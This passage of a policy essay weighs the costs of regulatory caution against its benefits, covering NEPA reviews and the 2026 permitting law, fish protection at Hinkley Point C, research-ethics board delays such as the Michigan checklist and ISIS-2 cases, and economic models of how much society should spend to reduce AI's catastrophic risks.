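The ruling also dealt with remedies, and this part is the best targeted. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* explains that a court does not always have to cancel an approval while the agency corrects a flawed statement. The Supreme Court suggested that judges should generally not cancel an approval unless the missing study might have led the agency to reject the project. This is close to the test for the bat survey. It would let an agency skip a study of glare but still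 require it to look carefully at a wetland that the power line might drain.

Waters (2026) reports in *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review* that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission cited the ruling when it changed one of its requirements for environmental analysis.

### From the SPEED Act to the law of December 2026

The SPEED Act, a bill to speed up environmental reviews, would have barred agencies from studying remote or speculative effects. The House passed it by 221 votes to 196 on 18 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Permitting Revamp Passes House, Faces Fresh Test in Senate* (2025), but it stalled in the Senate. Congress instead passed a broader bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

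The permitting bill had an unusual mix of supporters, including renewable-energy developers, oil and gas companies and the AFL-CIO, America's main trade union federation (Geman, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*, 2026). Many environmental advocates and several tribal groups opposed it. In the House, 46 Democrats voted for the bill and 165 against (CBS News, *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*, 2026).

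One provision of the bill gives opponents 150 days to sue over a review instead of up to six years. This reduces uncertainty without discouraging any study. Even David Bookbinder, who thinks the bill effectively repeals NEPA, considers 150 days more than enough for someone who took part in the review (Bookbinder (2026), in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*). Jones (2026), in *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*, points out that the deadline may be harder to meet for a community that first has to find a lawyer and read a technical report.

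Under the new and much blunter rule on remedies, a court that finds a review inadequate can only send it back to the agency, and the project may go ahead in the meantime. Losing a case over the power line would therefore not delay it, so the agency has no legal reason to write about glare or the wetland. Bookbinder expects agencies to put minimal effort into reviews. *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a letter from environmental law scholars (Camacho, Glicksman and colleagues, 2026), lists the lack of a remedy for a proven violation among twelve objections. This objection is strong, because a corrected study can't protect a wetland that the builders have already drained.

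The rule may not save much extra time, either. Bookbinder himself says courts had already become far more reluctant to cancel approvals, especially after *Seven County*, and the Breakthrough Institute's figures stop in 2022. In *What's Left of NEPA?*, Farber (2026) thought it remarkable that reformers still made it a priority to weaken the Act further after three years of dramatic weakening. The new law's benefit is only the delay it removes beyond what the earlier reforms removed, and nobody had measured how much delay remained. Supporters can reply that developers still couldn't predict which approvals a judge would cancel, and that lenders charge for such uncertainty. Congress could have dealt with that more narrowly by letting courts stop only work that would do irreversible harm.

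According to Waters (2026), in *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review*, the bill also limits impact statements to effects with a reasonably close causal connection to the project, and excludes those from separate existing or future projects. This removes much of the speculation, but it can also hide cumulative damage. If 50 projects each clear 1% of a forest, each statement could report a small loss while half the forest disappears.

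Finally, the law sets deadlines of one and two years for reviews, as EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026) reports. In the version introduced in September, the head of an agency that missed a deadline could not travel more than 25 miles on official business until the agency had finished the review. Penalizing delay is sensible when courts punish omissions, because it offsets the pressure to study too much, but that punishment is now mostly gone, so nearly all the pressure on agencies is to do less.

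### Protecting fish at Hinkley Point C

Environmental rules can also require expensive measures to reduce harm. Hinkley Point C, the nuclear plant under construction on the Somerset coast, will draw in more than 100,000 litres of seawater a second for cooling, and fish will come in with it. The planned protections are intakes that draw the water in slowly, a system that returns fish to the sea, and underwater loudspeakers that frighten fish away.

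Fingleton's review of nuclear regulation put the cost of the fish protection measures at about £700 million. It estimated that they would save 528 twaite shad, 18 allis shad and six river lampreys a year, plus one Atlantic salmon every 12 years. That is about 550 fish a year, or 33,000 over 60 years of operation, at roughly £21,000 per fish.

The Wildlife Trusts, a group of British conservation charities, replied that the loudspeakers accounted for only about £50 million of the total, and that the count covered a few protected species and left out millions of other fish. The fish counts seem to describe what the loudspeakers would add to the other two measures, so the marginal cost would be about £1,500 per protected fish, excluding maintenance. If the loudspeakers also spared a million other fish a year, the cost would fall below £1 a fish.

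A price per fish is a poor guide in any case, because the harm from losing 528 shad a year depends on the size of the population. Twaite shad breed in only a few British rivers, including some that flow into the same estuary. To judge whether £50 million is too much, the government would need to know how much the losses would reduce the number of shad that return to breed.

EDF, the plant's developer, had also objected that divers would risk their lives maintaining nearly 300 loudspeakers in fast, murky water. This was a risk-risk trade-off, but the government refused to drop the requirement in 2022. In 2025 EDF tested a newer ultrasonic device, which tagged shad largely avoided, and said it could install the device safely.

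## Research-ethics review: protecting subjects from small risks and losing the benefits of research

In the United States, a committee called an *institutional review board* usually has to approve a study on people before it can begin. NEPA only requires an agency to describe the harm a project may do, but these boards can demand changes to a study or forbid it in order to protect participants. However, extra protection can delay a study and its results, which can harm patients who need a better treatment.

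### Why review boards exist

From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to learn how the disease progresses untreated. The researchers lied to the men about their illness and kept penicillin from them even after it became the standard cure. The press exposed the study in 1972. Two years later, Congress passed the National Research Act, which required institutions seeking federal health research money to have review boards. The act also set up a commission to develop ethical principles.

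The commission's Belmont Report, published in 1979, said that researchers should respect people's right to decide for themselves, which in practice means obtaining informed consent. It also said that they should keep risks in proportion to benefits and spread the burdens of research fairly, instead of using whoever is easiest to recruit.

In 1991 the health department and 15 other federal agencies adopted the *Common Rule*, a single set of regulations based on these principles. It covers research they conduct or fund. IFP, a think tank that works on science policy, explains that the Food and Drug Administration had already adopted similar rules in 1981 for drug and medical device trials, including privately funded ones.

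### How the Common Rule sorts studies

How much review a study gets depends on whether it poses more than *minimal risk*. A risk is minimal if the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than what people face in daily life or in a routine medical or psychological examination.

Some low-risk studies, such as most anonymous surveys, are exempt from the rule's main requirements. A minimal-risk study of a listed type, such as one that takes small blood samples, can have expedited review, in which one experienced board member approves it. All other studies go to a meeting of the full board, which has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. A board may also waive consent for a minimal-risk study if requiring consent would make the study impracticable.

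This is a reasonable screening threshold, but boards find it hard to apply. Daily life carries some risk, including a nearly 2 in a million chance per day that an average American will die in an accident, and the Common Rule gives no figure for how much risk counts as minimal. In a 2004 survey of 188 board chairs by Seema Shah and colleagues, 23% thought that an allergy skin test on a child posed minimal risk, while 27% thought the risk was well above minimal.

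Before approving a study, a board must find that the study's risks are reasonable in relation to its benefits, including the value of the knowledge it may produce. This is a loose cost-benefit test, but the approval criteria don't require the board to consider the losses its own delay will cause.

### The Michigan checklist study

Central venous catheters, tubes placed in large veins, may cause 80,000 bloodstream infections and up to 28,000 deaths a year in American intensive care units. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) tested a simple programme to prevent these infections in 103 units, mostly in Michigan. Doctors had to wash their hands, use full sterile coverings, clean the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible and remove catheters that were no longer needed. Staff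 used a checklist and, except in emergencies, stopped anyone who skipped a step.

The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, so at least half the units had no infections in a typical quarter, though others still did. The estimated reduction was 66% in a statistical model that adjusted for differences between hospitals.

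The study had no randomly chosen comparison group, because every unit wanted to join the programme and choose when to start, and 48 of the 103 units supplied no baseline data. A similar English programme later found that infections were also falling in units that had not yet joined, so the checklist may have caused only part of the improvement. But AHRQ, the federal agency that paid for most of the work, reports that infection rates were still low 18 months after the units took part.

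A review board at Johns Hopkins University, where Pronovost worked, had classified the study as exempt, so the researchers did not seek consent from patients. Someone complained to the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the Common Rule for the health department. In July 2007 the office ruled that the study had needed proper review and consent. OHRP (2007) found that the board had used an exemption for existing records, although the infection data did not exist until the study began. The office listed eleven reasons for its ruling, including that the paper set out to test hypotheses, but in them it did not identify any patient whom the study had harmed or endangered.

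By November, the Michigan hospital association had told hospitals to suspend all activities under the project until a board approved them, according to OHRP's second letter (2007). The surgeon Atul Gawande wrote in the New York Times that the government had shut the programme down and called the decision "bizarre and dangerous", according to Relias Media's *Quest for excellence hits ethical impasse; landmark prevention program shut down*. But OHRP later described the activities that stopped as data collection and surveys. Doctors could still wash their hands and use the checklist as part of ordinary care.

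If every hospital had returned to its old habits for the three months of the suspension, about 40 patients could have died. The real number in Michigan was probably close to zero, because the hospitals had adopted the practices as standard care. The estimate of 40 starts from the 695 infections a year that the units reported before the programme. A 66% reduction would prevent about 460 of them. If 35% of those infections would have been fatal, the highest rate consistent with the paper's national figures, the programme was preventing about 160 deaths a year, or about 40 every three months. Delay elsewhere may have mattered more. Gawande reported that Johns Hopkins also had to halt its plans to extend the programme to New Jersey and Rhode Island.

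In February 2008, after many doctors protested, the office allowed the work to continue. OHRP (2008) explained that hospitals were now using the checklist only to care for patients, so the research rules no longer applied. It added that the original study would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent. The Hospitalist's *Boost QI Research* noted that the office had not significantly changed its position. A reply from HHS (2008) shows that in April Pronovost was still writing to the office about how the rules applied to the same programme in other states.

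The ethicist Mary Ann Baily, quoted in Respectful Insolence's *When human subjects protection stifles innovation* (2008), thought some protective regulations are "so poorly designed that they risk harming people instead". In this case the regulations were designed better than they were applied. The Common Rule already had a quick procedure for such a study, but Johns Hopkins skipped it, and the federal office took seven months to point this out.

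### What a long consent form may have cost in lives

Delay can do much more harm when it holds up a study's result. The ISIS-2 trial tested two treatments for heart attacks, aspirin and streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots. The Oxford unit CTSU ran the trial, and its *ISIS-2 Information for Participants* (2022) reports that hospitals recruited 6,213 patients in Britain and 10,974 in 15 other countries between March 1985 and December 1987. Patients who received both drugs were 42% less likely to die of heart or circulatory disease within five weeks than patients who received neither.

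The United States has more than four times Britain's population but recruited only about 400 patients for ISIS-2, a trial of heart attack treatments. British doctors could obtain consent by mentioning that the patient would be part of a study, while American doctors needed someone in the middle of a heart attack to sign a 1,750-word form. Rory Collins and other ISIS-2 investigators blamed the consent rules for the low American recruitment. They estimated that the trial would have finished at least six months sooner if the United States had recruited as many patients as Britain, and that the delay caused at least a few thousand unnecessary deaths worldwide.

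Their method multiplies the number of patients who could have had the treatment each year by the share it would save and the length of the delay. About 235,600 Americans a year were eligible, and the treatment lowered the risk of death by about 5.6 percentage points, so for the United States alone:

235,600 × 0.056 × 0.5 years ≈ 6,600 deaths

This estimate assumes that every eligible patient would get the new treatment. By 1998 American hospitals were giving clot-dissolving drugs to 76% of eligible patients, up from at most 1% before the trial. Multiplying by this 75-percentage-point rise lowers the estimate to about 4,900 deaths.

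The half-year is the weakest part of the calculation. American cardiologists may have had other reasons to stay out of ISIS-2, and nobody tested how many more patients would have joined with a shorter form. Doctors also had other evidence for streptokinase, because an Italian trial had shown in 1986 that it saved lives. The case for aspirin depended much more on ISIS-2, where aspirin alone cut deaths from heart and circulatory disease by 23%.

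ISIS-2 is also unusual, because heart attacks are common and the treatment worked extremely well. Most trials concern rarer conditions or find little benefit. Suppose that only one trial in 20 leads to a treatment that saves 1,000 lives a year. Delaying a randomly chosen trial by a month would then result in about four more deaths on average. This is far fewer than in ISIS-2, but an extra month of review would have to make a trial much safer to prevent four deaths among its subjects.

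American boards could have shortened the consent form without going as far as the British, who told some patients very little. In a comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the physician Simon Whitney, whose book *From Oversight to Overkill* criticises the American system, describes an experiment by Lynn Epstein and Louis Lasagna. People who read a short form understood the study better than people who read a long one, and were more likely to realise that the drug might be dangerous. In such a case, a shorter form saves time and protects subjects better.

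### Why boards err towards caution

A review board can err by approving a study that harms someone or by delaying one that would have saved people. When a research subject dies, the family knows which study was responsible, and officials usually investigate. When a heart-attack treatment arrives six months late, the patients who die in the meantime seem to have died only of heart attacks, and nobody blames the board. Boards and the officials who supervise them therefore have reason to be cautious.

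If a board asks for one more month of revisions to a typical trial, the delay leads to four deaths, by the rough calculation above. Revisions with a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing a subject's death aren't worth that delay. Yet a board member who asks for them runs almost no personal risk, while one who doesn't might have to explain the decision to an investigator.

In Whitney's account, boards worked tolerably well for about 25 years. Then, around the end of the 1990s, federal officials under pressure from Congress began suspending research at leading universities, often for trivial violations. Other universities hired administrators to make sure nobody could find fault with them, and these administrators gained much of the power that doctors on the boards had held.

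Jason Crawford, a writer on the history of technology, and others call this kind of process a *regulatory ratchet*. A scandal leads to a new requirement, and anyone who later proposes removing it seems not to care about safety, so it stays even if it achieves little. Lawsuits made environmental impact statements grow in a similar way. At Johns Hopkins in 2007, a mistaken exemption led to such a tightening even though no patient had been hurt. The university audited its other quality-improvement projects, and OHRP (2007) recorded that any project without proper review would need a board's approval and could not apply for an exemption.

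### What review costs

The reviews themselves are fairly cheap. Bioethics Today's *Jeremy Sugarman* reports that the boards at a group of major medical centres cost a median of about $742,000 a year to run, and that each review cost roughly $400 at busy centres and $600 at quieter ones. At those rates, having a separate board review the checklist study for each of its 67 hospitals would have cost about $27,000 to $40,000.

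The larger burden is on researchers' time, particularly when many boards review the same study. Lee Green and colleagues reported in 2006 on an observational study at 43 sites of the Veterans Affairs health system. One board exempted it, ten gave it expedited review, 31 required full review, and one rejected it as too risky. The research staff spent about 4,680 hours on the approvals. Since the boards reviewed the same protocol, differences in risk can't explain much of the disagreement. *Ethics review as a component of institutional approval* describes a Canadian project that only collected anonymised data from hospital charts. Ten boards had just minor comments, but getting approval at all 16 sites still involved a great deal of duplicated work and a significant delay.

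When many ethics boards review the same protocol, the fortieth does about as much work as the first but, like the sixth stool test for colon cancer, is much less likely to find anything new.

The overall burden of ethics review is harder to measure. Silberman and Kahn, in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, found enough evidence to conclude that review is a burden but not enough to estimate its size. Their one exception was research at many sites, where they thought review by several local boards was likely to be burdensome. FABBS's *NASEM Calls for Simplified Federal Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) reports that American researchers spend more than 40% of their federally funded research time on regulatory and administrative work, but this figure covers every kind of administration, so it is little help in judging ethics review.

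### Deaths in approved studies

In September 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old who controlled a rare liver disorder with drugs and a strict diet, volunteered for a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The trial was testing the treatment's safety and was not expected to cure him. He died four days after the injection. Federal investigators found that the researchers had not properly disclosed serious reactions in earlier patients and had treated Gelsinger even though his liver function was too poor to meet the trial's criteria. The director of the institute that ran the trial also had a financial stake in a company that might profit from the work.

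Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, died in June 2001 after inhaling the drug hexamethonium in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins. The researchers had missed reports from the 1950s that linked the drug to lung damage. They had also continued the study after an earlier volunteer developed a cough, and had not promptly told the board. In response, the federal office suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people, including studies unrelated to the drug.

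These deaths show that some research needs more scrutiny than it gets, but they don't show that review works, since review boards had approved both studies. The missing precautions were specific and inexpensive, such as a better literature search and a pause when a volunteer fell ill. A fuller consent form for a patient survey would not have prevented either death, but a board that spent less time on surveys would have more time to ask what doctors already knew about hexamethonium.

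The Living Library's *The Function of—and Need for—Institutional Review Boards* gives another reason to keep an independent check on research. Dan Markingson, who had a psychotic illness, was under pressure to join a study of antipsychotic drugs and was in no state to consent. The people running the study ignored warnings that he was getting worse, and he killed himself in 2004.

Abuse in research can also harm people who never took part. Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker estimated in 2018 that news of the Tuskegee study made Black men less willing to see doctors and cut their life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.5 years. They relied partly on comparing men who lived nearer to Tuskegee with men who lived further away, so other regional changes might explain some of the effect. But even if a million men lost only five weeks each, the total would be almost 100,000 years of life, about twice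 the loss from 4,900 heart-attack deaths if each victim lost ten years. This is a strong reason to prevent another study like Tuskegee, but it doesn't show that public trust depends on long consent forms.

Nobody has measured how much harm the boards prevent. Researchers may never propose dangerous studies if they expect a board to object, and when a board makes a study safer, the injuries it prevents can't be observed. Greg Koski, a former head of the federal office, admitted that there was no direct evidence that the process was preventing harm. In his review of Whitney's book, Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggests that the stricter system in place since the 1990s prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands. Neither number is reliable, since the first is a guess and the second depends on how well cases like ISIS-2 generalise. But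 the gap is so wide that moderate errors would not reverse the conclusion, and it would take a large hidden benefit, such as the effect on public trust, to do so.

An article in a medical journal proposed weighing the protection of subjects against lives lost to delay. Smith (2011), a consultant to the Center for Bioethics and Culture, rejected this comparison, replying that protection has come before speed since the Nuremberg Code, the principles that American judges set out after trying Nazi doctors. Putting protection first is a good reason not to experiment on people without their consent, however many lives it might save, but it doesn't justify every procedure that review boards have added since. A fortieth review of the same protocol doesn't protect anyone's right to refuse, so it is justified only if its benefits outweigh the harm from delay.

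### SUPPORT and the risks of ordinary treatment

Boards also need to distinguish the risks a study creates from those the patients would face anyway. The SUPPORT trial, which enrolled about 1,300 extremely premature infants between 2005 and 2009, led to a bitter dispute over this distinction. Too much oxygen can damage such infants' eyes, and too little can damage the brain or kill. Doctors commonly kept blood oxygen saturation somewhere between 85% and 95%. The researchers randomly assigned each infant to the lower part of that range (85% to 89%) or the upper part (91% to 95%).

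In the lower group, 19.9% of the infants died before leaving hospital, compared with 16.2% in the upper group. Among survivors, 8.6% of the lower group had severe eye disease, compared with 17.9% of the upper group.

In March 2013 the federal office told the University of Alabama at Birmingham, which helped lead the trial, that its consent form had failed to describe the risks of blindness, brain damage and death. Leaders of the National Institutes of Health and many ethicists objected that both ranges were normal care and that infants in the trial had fared no worse than others. The office's supporters replied that the trial had changed individual infants' treatment, since a doctor might otherwise have chosen a different level.

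Both arguments can be right. Suppose that, outside the trial, half of the infants would have received the lower range and half the upper. Random assignment would then move a quarter of all the infants from the upper range to the lower and another quarter the other way. The average risk of death would stay at about 18%, but joining the trial would change the treatment of half the infants. Nobody knew in advance which range was safer. Parents could still reasonably want to know that chance would decide their child's oxygen level and that the researchers were counting deaths, and a few plain sentences would have been enough to tell them.

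But such a trial is not necessarily more dangerous than ordinary care. A doctor could keep every infant at an oxygen saturation of 87% without asking a board or explaining the alternatives to parents, but needed permission to test whether 87% was too low. If 10,000 such infants a year received the lower range, a difference in mortality of 3.7 percentage points would mean 370 additional deaths a year until someone ran the trial.

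The office suspended its action against the university in June 2013 after the protests, but in draft guidance the next year it maintained that the risks of the treatments being compared can count as risks of the research. The consumer group Public Citizen made a similar complaint in 2017 about a trial that gave some heart-attack patients fewer blood transfusions. Its *Clinical blood cell transfusion trial made safer* argues that restricting transfusions could put lives at unacceptable risk. The trial's results, reported in 2023, pointed towards harm from fewer transfusions but were inconclusive. The concern was therefore plausible, but some doctors were already restricting transfusions, and a trial was the best way to learn whether they should stop.

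### Attempts to reduce the burden

What researchers usually call the 2018 revision loosened some of the Common Rule's requirements. According to HHS, the agencies proposed the revision in September 2015 and published the final version in January 2017. Most of it took effect in January 2019. The revision exempted harmless behavioural experiments on consenting adults, such as puzzles and games, and some research that reuses medical records under existing privacy law. It also ended yearly re-review for most minimal-risk studies and required consent forms to begin with a short summary. Since January 2020, most federally funded studies at several American sites have had to use a single review board.

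These changes show that regulators can loosen review requirements, but doing so took more than seven years from the government's first notice in 2011. The agencies also dropped a proposal to exclude certain quality-improvement work, so a new version of the Michigan study would probably still need at least expedited review.

Researchers disagree about whether the burden has fallen. Min-Fu Tsan, who defends the present system, argues that the single-board requirement has removed the delays from multiple reviews. Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, replies that several studies since 2018 found that the requirement had shifted the work or even increased it, partly because local institutions still conduct their own reviews. He also cites a median of 216 days between a study's kickoff call and approval by a central board, but that period includes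 the time researchers spent preparing their applications, so the board may not be responsible for most of it. His better evidence is an experiment in which "real-time" review cut the turnaround from 63 days to 18.8, which means that at least six weeks of the original wait were avoidable.

In September 2025 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published 53 options for simplifying research rules (Seger 2025, *NASEM Releases Report on Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies*). The options cover grants and animal research as well as studies on people. One principle in the report, *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025), is to match each new requirement to the risk involved. The Common Rule has tried to do this since 1991, so the main difficulty is getting institutions to use the lighter procedures they already have. Issues in Science and Technology's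 *Simplify Research Regulations* notes that agencies have carried out few of the recommendations from earlier reports, although the health department has simplified its peer review of grants.

The health department now plans another revision of the Common Rule. According to an official notice quoted in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), the revision would bring a "more risk-based application" of the protections and reduce administrative work. It would also change the definition of "undue influence", meaning improper pressure to take part in a study. The department had not published the proposed text when Gill wrote in September, and opponents were still discussing the revision as a plan in late October (butterchurn and Adaptive Arachnid (2026), in *Do you trust the Trump regime to rewrite the ethical standards*).

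Gill fears that the change would expose vulnerable people to exploitation. The rules on undue influence protect prisoners, poor patients and others who may find it hard to refuse to take part, as the men at Tuskegee did. Nobody can tell whether the fear is justified without the text of the change, but cutting duplicate reviews and shortening consent forms would be much safer ways to find savings.

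## How much a society should spend on AI's catastrophic risks

Railway and nuclear regulators decide whether to add to safety measures that are already expensive. Economists who have applied the same kind of calculation to advanced AI mostly conclude that society spends far too little on reducing its *catastrophic* risks. These include someone using AI to design a lethal virus, or people losing control of systems more capable than they are. The worst are *existential* risks, which include human extinction.

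### What removing a 1% risk is worth

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to set a budget. It starts from a value of a statistical life of $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% chance of death worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next 20 years, people could spread the payment over that time at $5,000 a year, or almost 6% of GDP per person.

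Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The pandemic response shows that a rich country will accept costs on this scale, at least once people are already dying, though Jones doesn't argue that the amount was right.

The $100,000 is a maximum, because it is the value of removing the whole risk for certain. A programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth $10,000 per person. To set a budget, Jones also needs to know how much each extra dollar lowers the risk.

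### Jones's model

In the model, people divide their income, y, between consumption, c, and safety spending, x. They choose the split that maximises

u(c) + [1 − δ(x)] × β × V, with c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the *utility*, or satisfaction, that people get from consuming now. The chance of extinction at the end of the period is δ(x), which falls as x rises. Jones usually makes the period ten years. V is the utility of the rest of people's lives if they survive, and β discounts it by about 1% a year because it comes later. The best split satisfies

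u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V.

The left side is the utility people lose by consuming one dollar less. The right side is how much spending that dollar on safety reduces the chance of extinction, multiplied by the value of the lives it protects. People should keep increasing safety spending until the two sides are equal.

For the effect of spending on risk, Jones assumes that

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

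With no spending, the risk is δ₀, which Jones sets at 1% in his baseline. Spending can remove at most a share φ of that risk. N people each pay x, so total spending is Nx, and α determines how effectively that spending reduces the risk. Jones sets α by choosing ξ, the share of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, φ and ξ are both one half, so spending one year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second would cut it only to 0.625%. Nobody has measured φ or ξ, and Jones chose both as plausible values.

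He then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
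| Value of a life is $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Halving the initial risk has the same effect on spending as halving the value of a life, because the model multiplies the two. The best budget is largest when spending is moderately effective. If spending barely reduces the risk, a large budget is pointless, and if it works very well, a smaller one is enough.

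Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the runs it was zero, typically because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

### An inconsistency in the calculation

These percentages are too high for the assumptions behind them. In the baseline, people spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $134,000 each, and their risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only $33,000 per person.

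The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones values the rest of an average American's life at 180 years of consumption, with some adjustments. The safety spending lasts ten years, but the model counts the lost utility for only one, so people in effect pay for one year of safety spending and receive the benefit of ten.

The problem is easier to see from the cost of each step. The table below uses Jones's curve and GDP of $85,000 per person, and each row gives the extra cost over the row above.

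| Spending a year for ten years | Risk that remains, starting from 1% | Extra cost per death prevented, starting from 1% | The same, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of GDP | 0.85% | $29m | $5.8m |
| 10% of GDP | 0.75% | $41m | $8.2m |
| 15% of GDP | 0.68% | $58m | $11.6m |
| 20% of GDP | 0.63% | $82m | $16.4m |

If the risk starts at 1%, even the first step costs more per life saved than $21.5 million, the US health department's high estimate of the value of a life. If the risk starts at 5%, the first two steps are worth their cost when a life is valued at $10 million.

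When people in the model pay for all ten years, the best spending is zero unless the initial risk is above about 2.4%. Jones's results for a ten-year period then apply to risks ten times as high, so spending 8.3% of GDP a year, for instance, is right for a risk of 5% rather than 0.5%. In a survey of AI researchers that he cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Anyone who accepts those estimates can keep his conclusion, although the researchers were not estimating the risk for the next ten years specifically. At the 1% he uses as a cautious baseline, the best spending is zero.

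Counting foreign lives would make spending look better again. The calculation includes only Americans, but extinction would kill eight billion people. If the United States paid alone and valued each foreign life at just $1 million, the risk at which spending became worthwhile would fall from 2.4% to about 0.7%.

Second, Jones's curve leaves out the cheap early measures that other fields have usually found. On his curve, the first billion dollars reduces risk barely more than the hundredth billion does. The best budget is therefore usually either zero or several per cent of GDP. It falls above zero but below 1% in fewer than 2% of his random runs.

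He also gives a rougher calculation that does not depend on this curve. The ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the product of three numbers: how responsive the risk is to spending, the size of the risk, and the value of a life in years of consumption. If 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level, the risk is 1%, and a life is worth 180 years of consumption, the ratio is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%. Spread over ten years, that is 0.18% of consumption a year, or about $100 per American and $34 billion nationally. The 0.01 is also a guess, but this calculation gives a positive budget even for a 1% risk.

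The value of a life is uncertain by a factor of about three, but this matters less than two other unknowns. Estimates of the risk differ by a factor of thousands, and nobody knows how much of the risk spending can remove.

### How much risk to accept in return for growth

Jones assumes that somebody will build advanced AI. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also ask whether it is worth building at all. (*P(doom)* is slang for the probability that AI leads to human extinction or something comparably bad.) They imagine a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and decides whether to build AI that can replace all human labour. Without it, consumption grows by 1.75% a year; building it either raises growth to 30% a year or kills everyone immediately. In their baseline, the planner should build it only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%.

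That ceiling depends mostly on *risk aversion*, written θ, which determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With θ at 1, the planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction. With θ at 1.5, the baseline, the ceiling is 0.28%, and with θ at 2 it is about 0.001%. When θ is above 1, utility has an upper limit. In the baseline, people today already have more than 99% of that maximum, so even enormous wealth can add less than 1% to their utility, while extinction would eliminate all of it.

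For the same reason, the assumed growth rate matters much less when risk aversion (θ) is high. Increasing the assumed growth rate after a successful gamble from 5% to 30% raises the tolerable risk from 9% to 45% when θ is 1, but only from 0.11% to 0.28% when θ is 1.5.

The 0.28% also depends on where the model sets utility at zero, which is meant to be bare subsistence. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year for someone who consumes $47,000 a year. If people instead consumed 100 times the subsistence level, the same formula would allow a risk of about 6%. That is about 20 times the published ceiling, but still far below many of the estimates of p(doom) that Growiec and Prettner collect.

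Better medicine could raise the tolerable risk further. In slides from August 2025, Jones describes his own earlier model of the same gamble, with growth of 10% a year. A planner with a θ of 1 would accept a 33% risk, and a more cautious one 2% or less. But if AI also halved mortality by curing diseases such as cancer, even a very cautious planner would accept 25%. The model treats a death from AI like a death from cancer, so curing disease can offset the risk from AI. People who think extinction is worse than eight billion separate deaths, because it also prevents future generations from existing, will reject that result.

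Growiec and Prettner then suppose that nobody can stop AI development, and calculate what the planner would pay to make it safe. They consider a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a 1% risk of extinction after 50 years. The planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year forever to remove both. The calculation uses a θ of 1, because with higher values the planner would give up almost everything.

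The result again depends on growth. With a discount rate of 3%, the planner would give up about 15% of consumption if AI raised growth to 5%, and 25% if it raised growth to 30%. The 25% would be easier to bear, because ten years of 30% growth makes people almost 14 times as rich. But like Jones's $100,000, these figures assume that the payment removes the risk completely. The paper has no equation for how spending lowers risk, so it can't show that spending 10% of consumption would achieve anything.

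### What the world spends now

*Safety Spending at Scale*, a rough compilation, puts global spending on AI safety in 2025 at $700 million to $1.25 billion. AI companies spent $400 million to $700 million of this, philanthropists $150 million to $250 million, and governments and universities most of the rest. The company figure includes the cost of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which also makes the products more useful, so the amount spent on reducing catastrophic risks is probably smaller.

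Spending on AI's catastrophic risks is growing quickly. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate of only about $50 million for 2020. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the philanthropic adviser Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025 and would direct roughly $350 million in 2026 if it kept up the pace of the first six months.

Even $2 billion a year would be far below the $34 billion from the corrected version of Jones's rough calculation. In his slides, he describes $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of American GDP, as easy to justify. An online essay, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025), uses his paper to argue that spending should be over a thousand times higher (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten), but this argument relies on the inflated percentages. An increase of 20 to 100 times is easier to defend, though it still depends on the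 guess about how effectively the money reduces risk.

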